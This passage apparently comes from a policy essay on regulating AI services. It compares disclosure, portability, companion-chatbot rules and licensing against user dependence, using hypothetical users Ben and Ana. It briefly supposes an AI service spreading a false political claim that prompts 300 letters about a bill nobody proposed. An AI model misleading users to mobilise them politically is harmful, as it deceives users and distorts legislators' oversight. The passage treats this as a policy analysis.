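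| Portability | Little change | Little change | Can leave |
| Companion chatbot rules | No change | No change | No change, since her dependence is practical |
| Early licensing or caps | May wait longer for the service | Little change | Less likely to get stuck if the review checks exports |

Only disclosure and limits on appeals help make support better informed. In the United States, neither can do much about a false political claim, so legislators and rival companies would have to explain the bill to Ben. Portability, companion chatbot rules and early licensing mainly reduce dependence. A government could adopt all three and still receive 300 letters about a bill that nobody had proposed. Laws declaring that AI is not a legal person would not affect the letters.

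Ana would still object under all of these rules, and her legislator should take her seriously. But her letter is evidence only that the service is good for Ana. If the AI also miscalculates the wages of her customers' employees, the legislator needs to hear from those employees too, but the accounting service has no reason to organize their letters.
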